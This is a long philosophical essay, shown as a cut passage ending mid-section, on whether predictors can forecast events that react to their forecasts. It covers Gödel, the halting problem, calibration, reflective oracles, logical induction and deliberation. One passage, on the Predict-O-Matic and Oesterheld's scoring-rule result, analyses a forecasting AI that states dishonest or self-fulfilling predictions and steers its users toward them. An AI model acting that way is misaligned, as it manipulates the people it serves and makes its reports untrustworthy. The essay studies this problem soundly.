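Rovelli, in *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, objects to this argument because the puzzle would still arise in a box with perfectly isolated walls, or in a suitably closed universe, where nothing unexpected can come in from outside. He also finds the argument redundant, because there are plenty of more ordinary reasons why nobody has enough information to predict the future with certainty.

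In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) replies to another commentator, Emily Adlam, who describes a process that flips a bit and then receives its own output as input, so that 0 would have to equal 1. Ismael answers that real processes are never completely isolated. A meteor could always break the chain, so there is at least one consistent outcome.

But the prediction can fail without a meteor. If we seal the predictor and the red and green box in a room, the predictor announces "red", the box flashes green, and determinism still holds. We only have to give up the assumption that the predictor would be right. Missing information also can't explain how badly the predictor does. Someone guessing by coin toss would be right about half the time with an ordinary lamp that flashes red or green, but never with this box. Yet a child who had seen the box work twice could predict it, as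 long as someone else supplied the input.

The total-state argument therefore shows that determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect predictor. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, goes further and counts Ismael among those who have looked for the explanation in the wrong place. This criticism is unfair because it doesn't account for the second half of her paper.

### A prediction on every route to the event

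The second half is about interference. The box does nothing until it receives a prediction, so every chain of causes leading to the flash passes through that prediction. To calculate what the box will do, the predictor has to know what it will itself predict. Once it settles on "red", it can work out that the box will flash green, but if it switches to "green", the box will flash red. Ismael calls trying to predict the box "a mug's game". Facts about the distant past don't help, because they affect the flash only through the prediction.

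In her reply to the commentaries, Ismael distinguishes interference from two more familiar problems, ignorance and disturbance. Ignorance arises when, for example, something blocks the view. Disturbance arises when measuring something changes it. Opening a fridge to check whether its light is on may turn the light on, and attaching a gauge to a bicycle tire lets some air out. In these cases there was a definite fact beforehand, and the measurement missed it. With interference, the fact itself depends on what the predictor says about it.

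This explains the version in which the predictor gives the device its prediction, but it doesn't quite explain Scriven's. If the device calculates the prediction for itself, its own calculation, not the predictor's, causes its behavior. Ismael sets this version aside. Rummens and Cuypers cover both, because their equations require only that *A* depend on *P*, and a shared past can produce that dependence as well as a direct signal can. "Causal" is therefore a slightly loose name for the limit, since the prediction need not cause anything.

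The name fits the noon question even less well. Ismael applies the phrase "causal rather than logical" to the red and green box, to contrast it with the database. Receiving the word "red" causes the box to flash green, but the database showing "no" doesn't cause the screen to show "no", because they are the same event. A defender of the causal view can therefore point to a causal link only in the box.

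Rovelli would drop the database example. He says that programming a computer to answer the question truthfully means programming it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no". These instructions are contradictory, and he sees no reason to worry about them. Anyone can build the red and green box, which needs no contradictory instructions. But nobody can build a machine that must tell the box its prediction and also be right, because those instructions are impossible in the same way as the truthful computer's.

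### The argument from the halting problem

Takács reports, and largely agrees with, a 2021 argument by Victor Gijsbers that the paradox is logical after all. The outside observer also needs a procedure for getting from the state of the universe and the laws to a prediction. If a device inside the universe can run the same procedure, it can do the opposite of what the procedure predicts, and the outside observer will be wrong too. On this view, if the universe can run the procedure, the failure follows from Turing's proof about the halting problem, even if the predictor isn't physical and nobody reveals the prediction.

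Syrakos replies that the halting problem is about unlimited time, whereas the box flashes at a fixed time, noon. He imagines simulating his own body to learn whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If the simulation covers fifty years and he doesn't say it, he might still say it in year fifty-one, and any longer simulation would leave the same doubt.

This is correct about the halting theorem, but Gijsbers does not need that theorem. Running the predictor and reversing its answer also works when there is a deadline, as in the construction by Wani and colleagues.

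Rummens also accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but denies that undecidability underlies every case. Nothing is undecidable in the red and green box, because anyone who has the predictor's default answer, including the predictor, can work out the flash in a second. He adds that a device built to oppose one procedure can't adapt if the outside observer switches to another, because no information about the change can reach it.

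But Rummens concedes to Gijsbers that nobody has said what powers an observer outside the universe is supposed to have, and he now thinks this is probably a good reason to drop the idea. The rest of his account does not need such an observer, because a second machine inside the universe can serve the same purpose if the box never receives its predictions.

Ismael had already given a shorter answer in 2019, when discussing a similar argument by Seth Lloyd. Like the oracle in Wolpert's argument, a predictor that could solve the halting problem would still fail to predict the box, so the halting problem can't be why it fails.

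Takács also gives her own argument, adapted from MacKay. Peter has a mechanical brain and a computer that correctly calculates tomorrow's decision from the state of that brain. He reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation is based on a state he is no longer in, and Takács concludes that he can't predict his own behavior. But a change in his brain doesn't always change his decision. Peter may read that he will order the fish and still order it. Takács would have to show that such a prediction can't succeed, and she shows only that it can fail.

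### Differences from incompleteness, and the replies

The causal view's simplest argument that the two limits differ is that another computer can answer the noon question. The same is true of people. In their commentary on Ismael, David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller note that a process of deliberation can predict its own outcome only by deciding, but that other processes can predict it too. Ismael agrees, as long as those predictions are not disclosed.

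A defender of the identity will rightly answer that incompleteness also depends on the system, since a stronger formal system can prove *G* even though *S* can't. But the second computer doesn't have to be stronger than the first. It can have the same data and software, as long as it controls a different screen and has a record of which screen that is. A second copy of *S*, with the same axioms, still can't prove *G*.

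Two databases can even answer each other's noon questions. Suppose the screen in Room 12 shows "yes" in answer to whether Room 13's screen will show "no", and the screen in Room 13 shows "no" in answer to the same question about Room 12. Both answers are true. (The databases need some way to agree on who shows which word, and other pairs of questions would defeat them, like the ones Wolpert puts to Alice and Bob.)

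Two consistent formal systems, *S* and *T*, can't each prove the other's Gödel sentence, at least if both are strong enough for Gödel's second theorem. For such a system, its Gödel sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent. So suppose *S* proves *T* consistent and *T* proves *S* consistent.

1. If *S* were inconsistent, it would contain a proof of a contradiction. *T* could check that proof, and so would prove that *S* is inconsistent.
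2. *T* also proves that *S* is consistent, so *T* would be inconsistent too.
3. *S* is strong enough to carry out steps 1 and 2, and it proves that *T* is consistent. It therefore proves that *S* is consistent.

By the second theorem, *S* would then be inconsistent. A system that proves another's Gödel sentence ranks above it in strength, and the weaker system cannot prove the stronger one's Gödel sentence in return, but databases have no such ranking.

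Another argument for the causal view is that neither the noon question nor the box needs Gödel's arithmetic. Defenders of the identity view can reply that Gödel used numbers only to get a formal system to describe itself, and that a machine with a screen has a simpler way to do this. That is a good reply if "the limit" means whatever the diagonal argument shows. But then the limit is no longer especially Gödel's, since a computer whose only mathematics is addition has no Gödel sentence and still can't answer the noon question.

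The noon question also differs from *G* in being about a contingent event. What the screen shows depends on physical facts such as its power supply, while *G* is a statement about numbers. Defenders of the identity view can reply that the impossibility isn't contingent. Whatever happens to the screen, it won't show the correct answer, and no change in the laws of physics would alter that. They are right, so the limit on the database can't be *purely* causal.

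Part of the difference remains, however. If *S* is consistent, it fails to prove a particular truth, *G*, which stays the same whatever anyone does with *S*. The correct answer for the database changes with what its screen shows, so there is no fixed truth that it always misses.

The main support for the causal view is that an engineer can cut the link between a prediction and the event. If the predictor writes "green" on a piece of paper and locks it in a drawer, while someone else tells the box "red", the predictor is right. The identity view has a better reply than it first seems: logicians can also cut a link, by removing multiplication from arithmetic, which leaves it complete but unable to describe its own proofs.

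But the logician's cut takes away the system's ability to describe itself, along with most of what makes arithmetic interesting, while the engineer's cut takes away no knowledge or vocabulary. With the paper in the drawer, the predictor can still describe itself, the box and its own prediction in full detail. Self-description is enough to produce an undecidable sentence in a formal system with enough arithmetic, but it causes the predictor no trouble unless the outcome depends on what it predicts.

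This seems to settle the matter in favor of the causal view for the red and green box. The noon question is harder to resolve because it counts whatever is on the screen as the database's answer, so there is no causal route between the answer and the screen to cut. If the programmers let the database answer in a sealed envelope, it could write "no", leave the screen blank, and be right about the screen. But someone could then ask whether the word in the envelope will be "no", which raises the same problem.

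## The view that a probability can be announced and still be right

A third view is that the noon question and the red and green box defeat a predictor only because they allow two answers. A predictor that can announce any probability between 0 and 1 can often find a *fixed point*, a prediction that is still correct after the world reacts to it.

Lawvere's theorem also fits this view. For probabilities, the closest equivalent to swapping "yes" and "no" is replacing *x* with 1 − *x*. This leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the theorem doesn't apply.

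### Published forecasts

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast of a social event, such as a market price, must become false once people act on it. They argued that it need not, as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon argued the same about elections that year. Publishing a poll forecast can lead some voters to join the candidate who is ahead and others to rally to the one behind, so a pollster's private estimate may be wrong once it is published. Simon argued that some adjusted figure would still be right after publication.

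For two candidates, the proof is short. Let *f*(*p*) be the share of the vote that one candidate receives if the pollster publishes *p* as that candidate's share. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so if *f* is continuous (has no jumps), some forecast from 0 to 1 is exactly right, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*. With more candidates, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous map from a solid triangle (or a similar shape in more dimensions) to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

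The same proof works for probabilities. Suppose drivers listen to a forecast of a traffic jam on a bridge, and some of them take another route. If the announced probability is *p*, the actual probability of a jam is

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

A forecaster who can only say "jam" or "no jam", which drivers hear as 1 and 0, will be wrong four times out of five with either answer. Announcing 0.8 doesn't work either, because it lowers the probability to 0.32. But announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct. The forecaster can find this number on paper by applying *f* repeatedly. Starting from 0.8, the results are 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and 0.539, each closer to 0.5 than the one before.

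Critics objected that Simon treated votes as continuous, although they come in whole numbers, and that mathematics alone can't establish what voters will do. The first objection matters little if a small change in the forecast moves only a few voters, because some forecast will then be very nearly right. The second is correct, because whether voters behave that way is an empirical question. Simon's argument shows only that publishing a forecast doesn't have to make it wrong.

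### A device that jumps

A counterpredictive device need not react gradually. Suppose a machine receives a forecast *p* of the probability that it will ring a bell. If *p* is below 0.5, it rings the bell, so the correct forecast was 1. Otherwise it stays silent, so the correct forecast was 0. There is therefore no fixed point, and every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

The noon question can take the same form if the database shows a number instead of a word and is asked for the probability that the number on its screen at noon will be below 0.5. If it shows 0.2, the correct probability is 1, and if it shows 0.7, the correct probability is 0. Replacing words with probabilities is therefore not enough to let the database answer correctly.

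A defender of probabilities might say that nobody should judge a forecast by one event. Neither a rainy day nor a dry one refutes a 70 percent forecast of rain. But over many days we can check whether a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, about 40 percent of the days with a 40 percent forecast, and so on.

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that forecasters who follow the rules of probability must be certain, by their own lights, that they will turn out to be calibrated. He doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that none can. He let the true probability of rain depend on the forecast *x* through a function with no fixed point:

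- If *x* is at most 0.5, the probability of rain is *x* + 0.5.
- If *x* is above 0.5, the probability of rain is 1 − *x*.

It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on 30 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Dawid found a different proof, according to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008). Replacing the bell with rain in the bell machine also gives a simple proof, because it then rains on every day with a forecast below 50 percent and on no other day.

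### Forecasts drawn by lot

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this result by letting the forecaster choose each forecast at random, for example announcing 70 percent with probability one third and 50 percent with probability two thirds. They proved that a suitable random method is calibrated in the long run, even against an adversary who controls the weather and knows the method and all past forecasts, but not today's draw.

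Foster and Hart (2021) explain such results in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* by showing that a forecaster can arrange for new errors to offset old ones. Suppose the forecaster has announced a 40 percent chance of rain on ten days and a 50 percent chance on ten others. It rained on six of the 40 percent days, two more than forecast, and on four of the 50 percent days, one fewer than forecast. Squaring these two differences and adding them gives a total error of 4 + 1 = 5.

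Today the forecaster announces 40 percent with probability one third and 50 percent with probability two thirds. The expected total is then about 5.42 if it rains and 5.35 if it doesn't, so the rain-maker's choice has little effect on it. Over time the differences stay small compared with the number of days, and a finer scale of forecasts makes them even smaller.

Drawing forecasts at random keeps them calibrated only if the rain-maker acts before learning which forecast was drawn. A rain-maker who hears the forecast first can follow the bell machine's rule and ruin the calibration, so random drawing does not help against the red and green box.

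Foster and Hart also describe a method that works even if everyone hears the forecast in advance. It uses no randomness, but it depends on a more lenient test called continuous calibration, which pools days with nearly equal forecasts. Suppose a forecaster facing the bell machine announces 0.499 and 0.501 on alternate days. The bell rings on all the 0.499 days and none of the 0.501 days, so each forecast is far off when judged separately. When the days are pooled, the average forecast is about one half, which matches how often the bell rings.

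Foster and Hart argue that this leniency does little harm, because people making decisions seldom care about the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 percent. That is true of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but anyone who knows how the bell machine works can use the third decimal place to predict the bell every time.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Computer programs that predict one another face the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that programs can consult about other programs, including those that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle follows three rules.

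- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, where the rules allow a random answer. If the query is about 0.3 instead, the oracle answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, and the program outputs 1 the other 30 percent.

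The third rule removes the jump that defeated the forecaster in the bell example. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the bell machine's line drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5 without crossing the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. Allowing any odds at the threshold fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, which itself extends Brouwer's theorem to cases where a point may have a range of permitted values.

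In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs with each other's code can't both predict each other correctly, because each would then choose the winning reply, and one of them has to lose. With a reflective oracle, each program can query it about which choice is more likely to win. The oracle's answers are random, and each program plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In general, such programs play a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

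The oracle can give the odds of the contrary program's output, but it can't predict the output with certainty. It is also uncomputable, by a version of the diagonal argument. Suppose an ordinary program could calculate how often the oracle answers "yes" to a given question. A second program could then calculate that frequency for a question about itself, and output 0 if the frequency was at least one half and 1 otherwise. The second program involves no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

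Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). This means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's probabilities, though it may never be able to tell how close they are. The paper also raises a more practical difficulty, which is that players can predict each other this way only if they all use the same oracle, and that assumption is hard to justify.

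### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a predictor that an ordinary computer can run, given enough time. The predictor runs a simulated market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so its price works like a probability. The prices must not let any efficient trading strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Each day the predictor works out how the simulated traders would respond to every set of prices, and uses Brouwer's theorem to find prices at which they can gain almost nothing.

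This market can include statements about its own prices. For each day *n*, one such statement is "On day *n*, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would sell. The prices of these statements provably converge to 80 cents as *n* grows.

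The proof requires traders' orders to change continuously with the price, so nobody can buy heavily at 79.99 cents and sell heavily at 80. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from whether it is above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent." If you are confident that the claim is true, that makes it false, but doubting it enough to go below 80 percent makes it true, so your estimate hovers around 80 percent.

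On any particular day the price is still a definite number, either below 80 cents or not. Someone with enough computing power to repeat the calculation can find out which. The market avoids being exploited, but it sets the price without first determining the answer.

It gives up certainty and any useful guarantee about a particular date. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists drawbacks that include inefficient use of resources and guarantees that hold only in the limit or "with poor convergence bounds". The theorem doesn't rule out a bad answer if someone asks the market today about today's price.

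The market prices Gödel's sentence *G* differently. Suppose the market's theorems come from a consistent formal system *S* that includes enough arithmetic. Since *S* neither proves nor refutes *G*, the price of *G* settles strictly between zero and one dollar. But *G* is true whatever its price, so no reaction pushes the price toward a particular value. The best price for *G* would be a dollar, whereas 80 cents is the best the market can do for the statement about 80 cents. Allowing probabilities removes the need for a yes-or-no answer in both cases, but a fixed point solves only the problem of a prediction that affects whether it is true.

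### Predictors that include themselves

A fixed point for one question doesn't show that a predictor can learn about a whole world that contains it. The standard model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, weights every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world with another AIXI in it. It also treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it predicts.

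*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Their predictor, a "reflective universal inductor", takes a weighted average over programs that describe possible worlds. These programs may consult an oracle about the predictor's own probabilities. As with reflective oracles, the oracle may answer randomly only when the probability in the question is exactly right. The paper proves that such a predictor exists and that its probabilities approach the true ones in any world that one of its programs describes.

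Suppose a world produces a series of ones and zeros. At each step it queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives "1" a probability above 0.5, then produces 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any probability other than 0.5 would be off by more than 0.5. Since the errors must shrink toward zero, the predictor must eventually give exactly 0.5 every time, and the digits must come out at nearly even odds. The predictor has then learned all there is to learn about this world's probabilities, but it still can't predict the next digit.

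The predictor in the proof isn't computable, and all agents who use it must have the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues show that the older reflective oracles avoid the restrictions on prior beliefs and planning, but those oracles may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. It is also unclear whether a given set of prior beliefs allows only one reflective universal inductor.

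### More than one correct forecast

Uniqueness matters because a forecaster who can choose among several fixed points partly decides what will happen. Suppose a newspaper announces that a bank will fail with probability *p*, and worried customers then make the actual probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. As with the self-confirming question, the newspaper can announce either that the bank will survive or that it will fail, and be right.

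Rewarding accuracy can make the problem worse. A common method is to penalize a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the forecast doesn't influence the event, the true probability has the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

When the forecast does influence the event, the forecaster can also lower the penalty by making the event easier to predict. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* of a flour shortage sends people to the shops and makes the actual probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only correct forecast is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing that a shortage is certain overstates the risk, but it raises the actual probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.2.

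Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors proved that this problem is general: for every strictly proper scoring rule, the world can react in some way that makes a dishonest forecast the best one. They also showed that a well-chosen rule can bring the best forecast very close to an honest one.

Abram Demski explored a similar worry in a 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine whose forecasts begin to shape events. Readers disagreed about whether a machine trained only for accuracy would seek out self-fulfilling predictions. Some thought training would favor any version that happened to make them, since those predictions come true. Others replied that this can't happen if the machine learns only from past records its forecasts could not have affected.

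The second group is right about how the machine learns, but the machine's forecasts can still become self-fulfilling in use. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it says. If the machine keeps learning from the results, it will repeat the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the person will become more and more predictable, even though nobody programmed the machine to look for a fixed point. One proposed safeguard is to ask it only about situations where nobody can see its predictions.

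Self-confirming beliefs can also survive because nobody tests them. Meulemans and colleagues show that any fixed pattern of behavior can be the best choice under some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. An agent that expects disaster if it ever changes its routine will keep to the routine, so it never finds out whether it was right.

In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic connect beliefs of this kind to Gödel. The construction that gives a formal system a sentence about its own proofs also works for a system that revises its beliefs as the world changes. Pavlovic and Pavlovic use this construction to build beliefs that already contain a revision for every change the system might observe, so no observation can refute them. They compare this to a salesman who makes a false claim to close a deal, confident that he can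 find further claims to support it.

Their informal summary of Gödel's proof mistakenly gives "γ or not-γ" as a truth that arithmetic can't prove, although ordinary logic proves every statement of that form. The argument about beliefs doesn't rely on this mistake, but it does rely on a language that can describe every change in advance. So it shows that unfalsifiable systems of belief are possible, but it isn't evidence that actual chatbots have them.

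### What a correct 0.5 is worth

Even when there is only one fixed point and the forecaster reports it honestly, the forecast may be nearly useless. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer for their own methods and suggest "backcasting" instead, because the methods only keep past forecasts calibrated and don't predict whether it will rain. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes the troubling consequence that a meteorologist who knows nothing about the weather can pass the same calibration test as an expert who knows the process behind it.

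Some fixed points carry information. If few drivers listen to the traffic forecast, so that the probability of a jam is 0.97 − 0.02*p*, the correct announcement is about 0.95, which is useful to know. A published vote share of 52 percent can be exactly right and also show who will win. The view is completely right in these cases because the world's reaction is weak or gradual enough to leave something to predict.

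But the view was supposed to explain the noon question and the red and green box, where the reaction reverses every answer. In those cases, a correct probability is no more informative than a coin toss. For example, a forecaster for the bell machine who announced 0.499 yesterday and announces 0.501 today may have a perfect record by the lenient test and still have no idea how to answer "Will it ring?" Anyone who hears today's number and knows the machine's rule can tell that it won't.

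## Whether an agent can predict the choice it is making

According to the fourth view, an agent settles its next act by choosing it, so a forecast of that act has no place in that choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi put this as "deliberation crowds out prediction". For example, a customer looking at a café menu may wonder what she will order. Because she is the one ordering, she would ordinarily find out by deciding, though she could also look to evidence, such as having ordered tea on seven of her last ten visits.

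Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong thesis. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing can't be certain that she will, or won't, take a particular option. The strong thesis is that she has no probability at all for taking it. This sounds odd, because a waiter who knows her can give a probability of 0.7 to her ordering tea, and she could have done the same yesterday. The main defenders of the strong thesis, Wolfgang Spohn and Levi, base it on what probabilities are for.

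### A bet on tea

Spohn proposed in 1977 that a good mathematical model of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. One of his arguments is that these probabilities are of no use in making the choice. A customer choosing between tea and coffee needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like the result, and learning that she will probably order tea doesn't help her with either.

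White (2021), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees, and gives the example of someone in bed who thinks he will probably stay there. If he took this as a reason to get up, and it convinced him, he would no longer think he was likely to stay, so he would no longer have that reason.

Spohn's other argument is about betting. Philosophers and economists often measure how strongly a person believes something by the price she would accept for a bet on it. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.7, her fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is $70, and she should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

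Based on the customer's record, the probability that she will order tea is 0.7. Today she would rather have coffee, and it would take more than $4 to make her order tea instead. If someone offers her a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if she orders tea, she should buy it, order tea and make $30. At $90 she would still make $10, which is more than the $4 needed to change her order. The highest price she should pay depends on the prize.

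| Prize if she orders tea | Price at which the ticket stops being worth buying | Probability this price implies |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $96 | 0.96 |
| $10 | $6 | 0.6 |
| $4 | $0 | 0 |

She can't believe all three. The price reflects how much profit it takes to change her order, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought tea was.

Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes she is certain that she will order whatever is best for her. If so, she was already certain that she would order coffee before anyone mentioned a ticket, so she never had a probability of 0.7 for tea. Such certainty also violates the weak thesis, which Spohn surely didn't mean to deny.

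The argument still works if she thinks it only likely, not certain, that she will follow the money. The offer of a $100 ticket then raises her probability of ordering tea, perhaps to 0.95, and we can't work out from any price she names afterwards what it was before. But the same argument applies to next Friday's order, because a ticket she buys today would give her a reason to order tea on Friday, and Levi himself thinks people can assign probabilities to their later choices. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by imagining that she forgets the ticket as soon as she has bought it. That would give a usable price for Friday's order, but not for one she is placing now, because she has no time to forget.

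So Rabinowicz accepts that she has no fair betting price for the tea she is deciding about. He concludes that she can still have a belief without a betting price to match it. This seems right, just as a bicycle tire has a pressure even if the gauge lets air out and gives a poor reading.

He also describes a bet that wouldn't influence her choice. She names a price for a $100 ticket without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it, and with no idea which is more likely. She expects to lose $10 if she names $60 and has to sell, or if she names $80 and has to buy. Only a price of $70 avoids an expected loss in both cases. As long as she orders before learning whether she is buying or selling, the deal gives her no reason to favor tea or coffee. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain, so the method is no use for measuring beliefs in practice.

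### Levi's argument

Levi tries to show that assigning probabilities to one's own options would leave no role for rational choice. In this example, the same customer prefers coffee.

1. Offer her a ticket that pays $100 if she orders coffee. She can buy the ticket and order coffee as one package, so no price up to $100 would cost her anything. If her price measures her belief, she must be certain that she will order coffee.
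2. An option is open to her only if she thinks she might take it. Tea is therefore no longer an option.
3. Rules of rational choice are supposed to separate good options from bad ones, but now only the good one is left.

The same reasoning applies to every choice. Levi thinks the rules must sometimes exclude an option, so he drops the assumption that the agent assigns probabilities to her options.

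Rabinowicz disputes the first step. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he should not accelerate. Similarly, the customer may be willing to buy the ticket and order coffee, yet unwilling to pay $100 for the ticket if she has any doubt about what she will order.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that a deliberating person controls the whole package, so that doubt can't arise. He says that someone who considers the bet by itself is no longer deliberating. But then the price measures what she can bring about, not what she expected before the offer. Levi more or less agrees, since he says that a betting price in this setting, if there is one, doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

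### Believing whichever you like

Carl Ginet defended a form of the weak thesis in 1962. He argued that nobody can know what they will decide before they decide it, because someone who already knows has nothing left to decide. If decisions had causes, he argued, a person could in principle learn them and so know the decision in advance. Since he held that this is impossible, he concluded that decisions have no causes.

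The last part doesn't follow, because an event can have causes without being predictable by everyone. The flash of the red and green box has ordinary causes, yet a predictor that must tell the box its prediction can't get it right.

J. David Velleman gave another explanation of why choices feel open, based on what he called epistemic freedom. Evidence normally supports at most one of two conflicting beliefs. But suppose the customer does whatever she believes she will do. She will then be right whether she believes she will order tea or coffee, so she is free to believe either, though not both. Velleman thought we mistake this freedom for a gap in the causes of what we do. He held that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief of this kind. Ratoff (2024) also defends the view that intentions are beliefs about what one will do.

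Ismael reaches a similar view by considering the self-confirming question. The database will be right whichever word it shows, so evidence doesn't restrict its answer, and it can choose on some other basis. If "yes" would also switch on the heating, for instance, the database could show "yes" on cold days. Ismael treats a decision as an answer of this kind, because whatever a person decides is her decision. She can't learn what she will decide by waiting, because there is nothing to observe until she decides.

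Ismael suggests that people first treat their decision as free and then use it to predict what follows, including whether they will carry it out. Someone who decides to raise a hand can be nearly sure it will go up, but should be less confident about carrying out a decision to exercise more this month.

This is a good account of the self-confirming question, but it has limits. A smoker is free, in Velleman's sense, to believe he will quit only if the belief will make him quit, and his past attempts are evidence about whether it will. The waiter can also still use the customer's record, even though she is free to ignore it.

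Treating the database as choosing a word instead of predicting one also doesn't help with the noon question. The database can choose "no" and show "no", so the choice succeeds, but "no" is still the wrong answer.

### The cost of having no probability

Yesterday the customer thought there was a 0.7 probability that she would order tea today. She remembers the record she based this on, and nothing has happened to discredit it. Rabinowicz asks why she should lose the belief just because she has started to choose. One could reply that she still has the belief, but the part of her mind that makes decisions can't use it. He answers that there is no need to hide the belief from that part if it does no harm.

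She would have to give up other beliefs too. Suppose she thinks the café will run out of lemons today with probability 0.9 if she orders tea and 0.4 if she doesn't. If *r* is her overall probability that the lemons will run out, then

P(tea) = (*r* − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4)

If *r* is 0.75, the probability of tea is 0.7 again. So if she can't have a probability for tea, she can't have one for the lemons either. Spohn and Levi both accept that the strong thesis extends this far. A surgeon who is still deciding whether to operate can then say how likely the patient is to survive with the operation and without it, but has no overall probability of the patient's survival. That seems a lot to give up, especially if the surgeon is nearly sure to operate.

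In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Hájek answers the main arguments for the thesis, including the one from betting, and suggests many theoretical uses for these probabilities. According to Vavova's commentary on the paper, he also thinks the thesis has absurd consequences and conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory. Rabinowicz suggests a practical use. If an option looks unattractive and you are unlikely to choose it, you can spend less time thinking about it.

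James Joyce, who defended such probabilities in 2002, nevertheless accepts most of Spohn's first argument. He agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he sees no need to ban the probabilities, because they drop out of the calculation. In his version, the expected value of an act *A* is

V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* ‖ *A*) *u*(*A*, *S*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *S*. P(*S* ‖ *A*) is the probability of *S* on the supposition that the agent does *A*, and *u*(*A*, *S*) is how good the result would be. The probability of *A* doesn't appear, so a belief about what she will order doesn't directly affect how good tea looks.

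Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think that the remaining disagreement is largely about terminology, or about which model of belief one uses. In a model like Frank Ramsey's, which defines degrees of belief by betting behavior, a person has no degree of belief about the act she is choosing, but in a slightly extended model she does. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they argue that Joyce accepts the point about models like Ramsey's, and that his dispute with Levi is mostly about whether an intention counts as a belief.

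This is a fair description of the tea case. People can agree that the customer's betting price doesn't measure her belief and still disagree about whether to call that belief a probability. But some theories of choice yield no recommendation without that probability.

### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and written it down as their meeting place. Suppose these predictions are right 99 percent of the time.

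Causal decision theory tells people to judge an act by what it would bring about. The man can't change what Death has written, so he has to use his current beliefs about it, and these depend on where he expects to go. If *p* is his probability of going to Aleppo, the probability that Death is waiting there is

0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

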